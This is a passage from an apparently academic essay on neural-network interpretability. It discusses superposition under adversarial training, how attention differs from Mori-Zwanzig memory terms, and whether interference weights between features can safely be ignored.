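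Their evidence from a real image classifier, ResNet18, is indirect, since nobody can yet adjust or directly measure superposition in such a network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed the activations of adversarially trained versions more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But adversarial training could make activations easier to reconstruct without reducing superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) estimates the number of features from the entropy of autoencoder activations and finds that adversarial training does not always reduce it, and can increase it when the task is simple relative to the network's capacity. Shi and colleagues seem right to conclude from these conflicting results that the link is established in controlled examples but that its importance in ordinary deep networks is unresolved.

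Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack raised the average number of active features in the last stage of ResNet18 from 126 to 351. If all the features were equally strong and their overlaps random, this alone would increase the typical interference by a factor of 1.67. A closure's bias or noise term fitted to ordinary images would therefore be too small on attacked ones, even if the attack did not deliberately align the interference.

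A closure could be fitted to adversarial inputs as well as ordinary ones, much as the network itself is in adversarial training. The danger from adversarial inputs comes from averaging the interference and dropping terms, so a researcher who records every feature doesn't need a closure for the interference on any input.

### Attention reads the past directly

For each token, an attention head computes a weighted sum over that token and all earlier ones:

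$$\text{output}_t = \sum_{s\le t} \alpha_{ts}\, V h_s.$$

Here $h_s$ is the vector of token $s$, and $V$ is a fixed matrix. The formula looks like a memory term, but the weights $\alpha_{ts}$ depend on the contents of the tokens, whereas the weight of the past in Mori's equation depends only on the delay. In attention, a name 500 tokens back can get more weight than the previous word, and in the next sentence it may get almost no weight.

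The two kinds of memory also have different origins. Mori-Zwanzig memory depends on the choice of variables. Attention is part of the architecture, so the computation at a token uses earlier tokens even if the dictionary for that token's vector is complete. The model also stores the information it uses from earlier tokens, so it doesn't have to compress the past into one running state, as the recurrent networks with temporal superposition did.

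One can avoid the problem by treating the vectors of all tokens at a given layer as a single state, with depth as time. Attention then couples token positions within that state and needs no memory term. Pressure in an incompressible fluid acts similarly, since the pressure at one point depends on the velocity everywhere else at the same moment. However, the influence of each region of fluid weakens with distance, while attention between tokens need not.

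For 1,000 tokens in a model with 4,096 dimensions, the full state has about 4.1 million numbers. Tracking a single token makes the state smaller, but any measured memory then includes the effects of attention. Removing attention to make the problem tractable, as Haggi-Mani and Rish did, also removes the network's ability to use context.

### Can researchers ignore interference?

Olah and colleagues would like to set interference weights aside. They accept that these weights do connect features but regard them as "essentially noise". They expect the weights would disappear if one could expand the network so that every feature had its own dimension and then continue training. But they caution that if the features were imperfectly separated, training would slightly favor keeping some interference weights, and that the extra room might lead to new connections or new superposition.

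They want to describe what a model does in general, whereas an attribution graph explains only one output on one prompt. With millions of features or more, a general description may be feasible only if most of the connections can be left out. For alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend, they care most about the weights that training has made useful. They think the claim that one can ignore the rest is probably at least roughly true, but they are not fully convinced and write that it "warrants serious scrutiny". They also think that whether a mechanistic analysis of whole models is possible may depend on this claim. The note is informal, and they ask readers to treat all its claims with low confidence.

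Whether a weight counts as interference can depend on the definition. In the earlier example, two features always have the same value and share one dimension, so every virtual weight, from each feature to itself and to the other, is ½. In an ideal network, each feature would connect only to itself, with a weight of 1. The connections between the two features are interference by that standard. But removing them would halve both readouts and increase the loss, so they are real if judged by their effect on the loss.

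The definition based on the loss has a different weakness. It averages over ordinary data, so a rare but important behaviour could disappear from the description without visibly changing the average loss. If a weight changes the loss by 5 nats on one token in ten million, its average effect is 0.0000005 nats. Two hundred such weights would add up to 0.0001 nats, which is how much the loss rose when Turner and colleagues removed 45% of the virtual weights in their small transformer.

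Filters that need little compute have the same problem. Olah and colleagues tried four in their toy models: the size of a weight, its average effect, a version of that effect that favours strongly affected targets, and how often the weight has any effect. All but the first depend on the data. *Circuit Insights* (2025) makes a similar criticism of a method that strengthens connections between features that are often active together. The adjusted weights can differ greatly from the originals, and they change with the dataset. A filter of this kind also removes the connections between features that are never active together in ordinary text. According to Stevinson and colleagues, adversarial inputs activate features in such combinations.

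Physicists call a quantity dangerously irrelevant if it shrinks under coarse-graining but still affects the large-scale behaviour. Greenspan and colleagues list features of this kind among the ways their programme could fail. Viscosity in turbulence behaves much like this. It has almost no direct effect on large eddies, and the rate at which they lose energy hardly depends on its value. But if a simulation sets viscosity to zero and puts nothing in its place, energy builds up at the smallest resolved scales and eventually makes the large ones inaccurate too. Testing whether interference weights are dangerous in this sense would mean comparing a network with its pruned copy on rare and adversarial inputs as well as on average loss.
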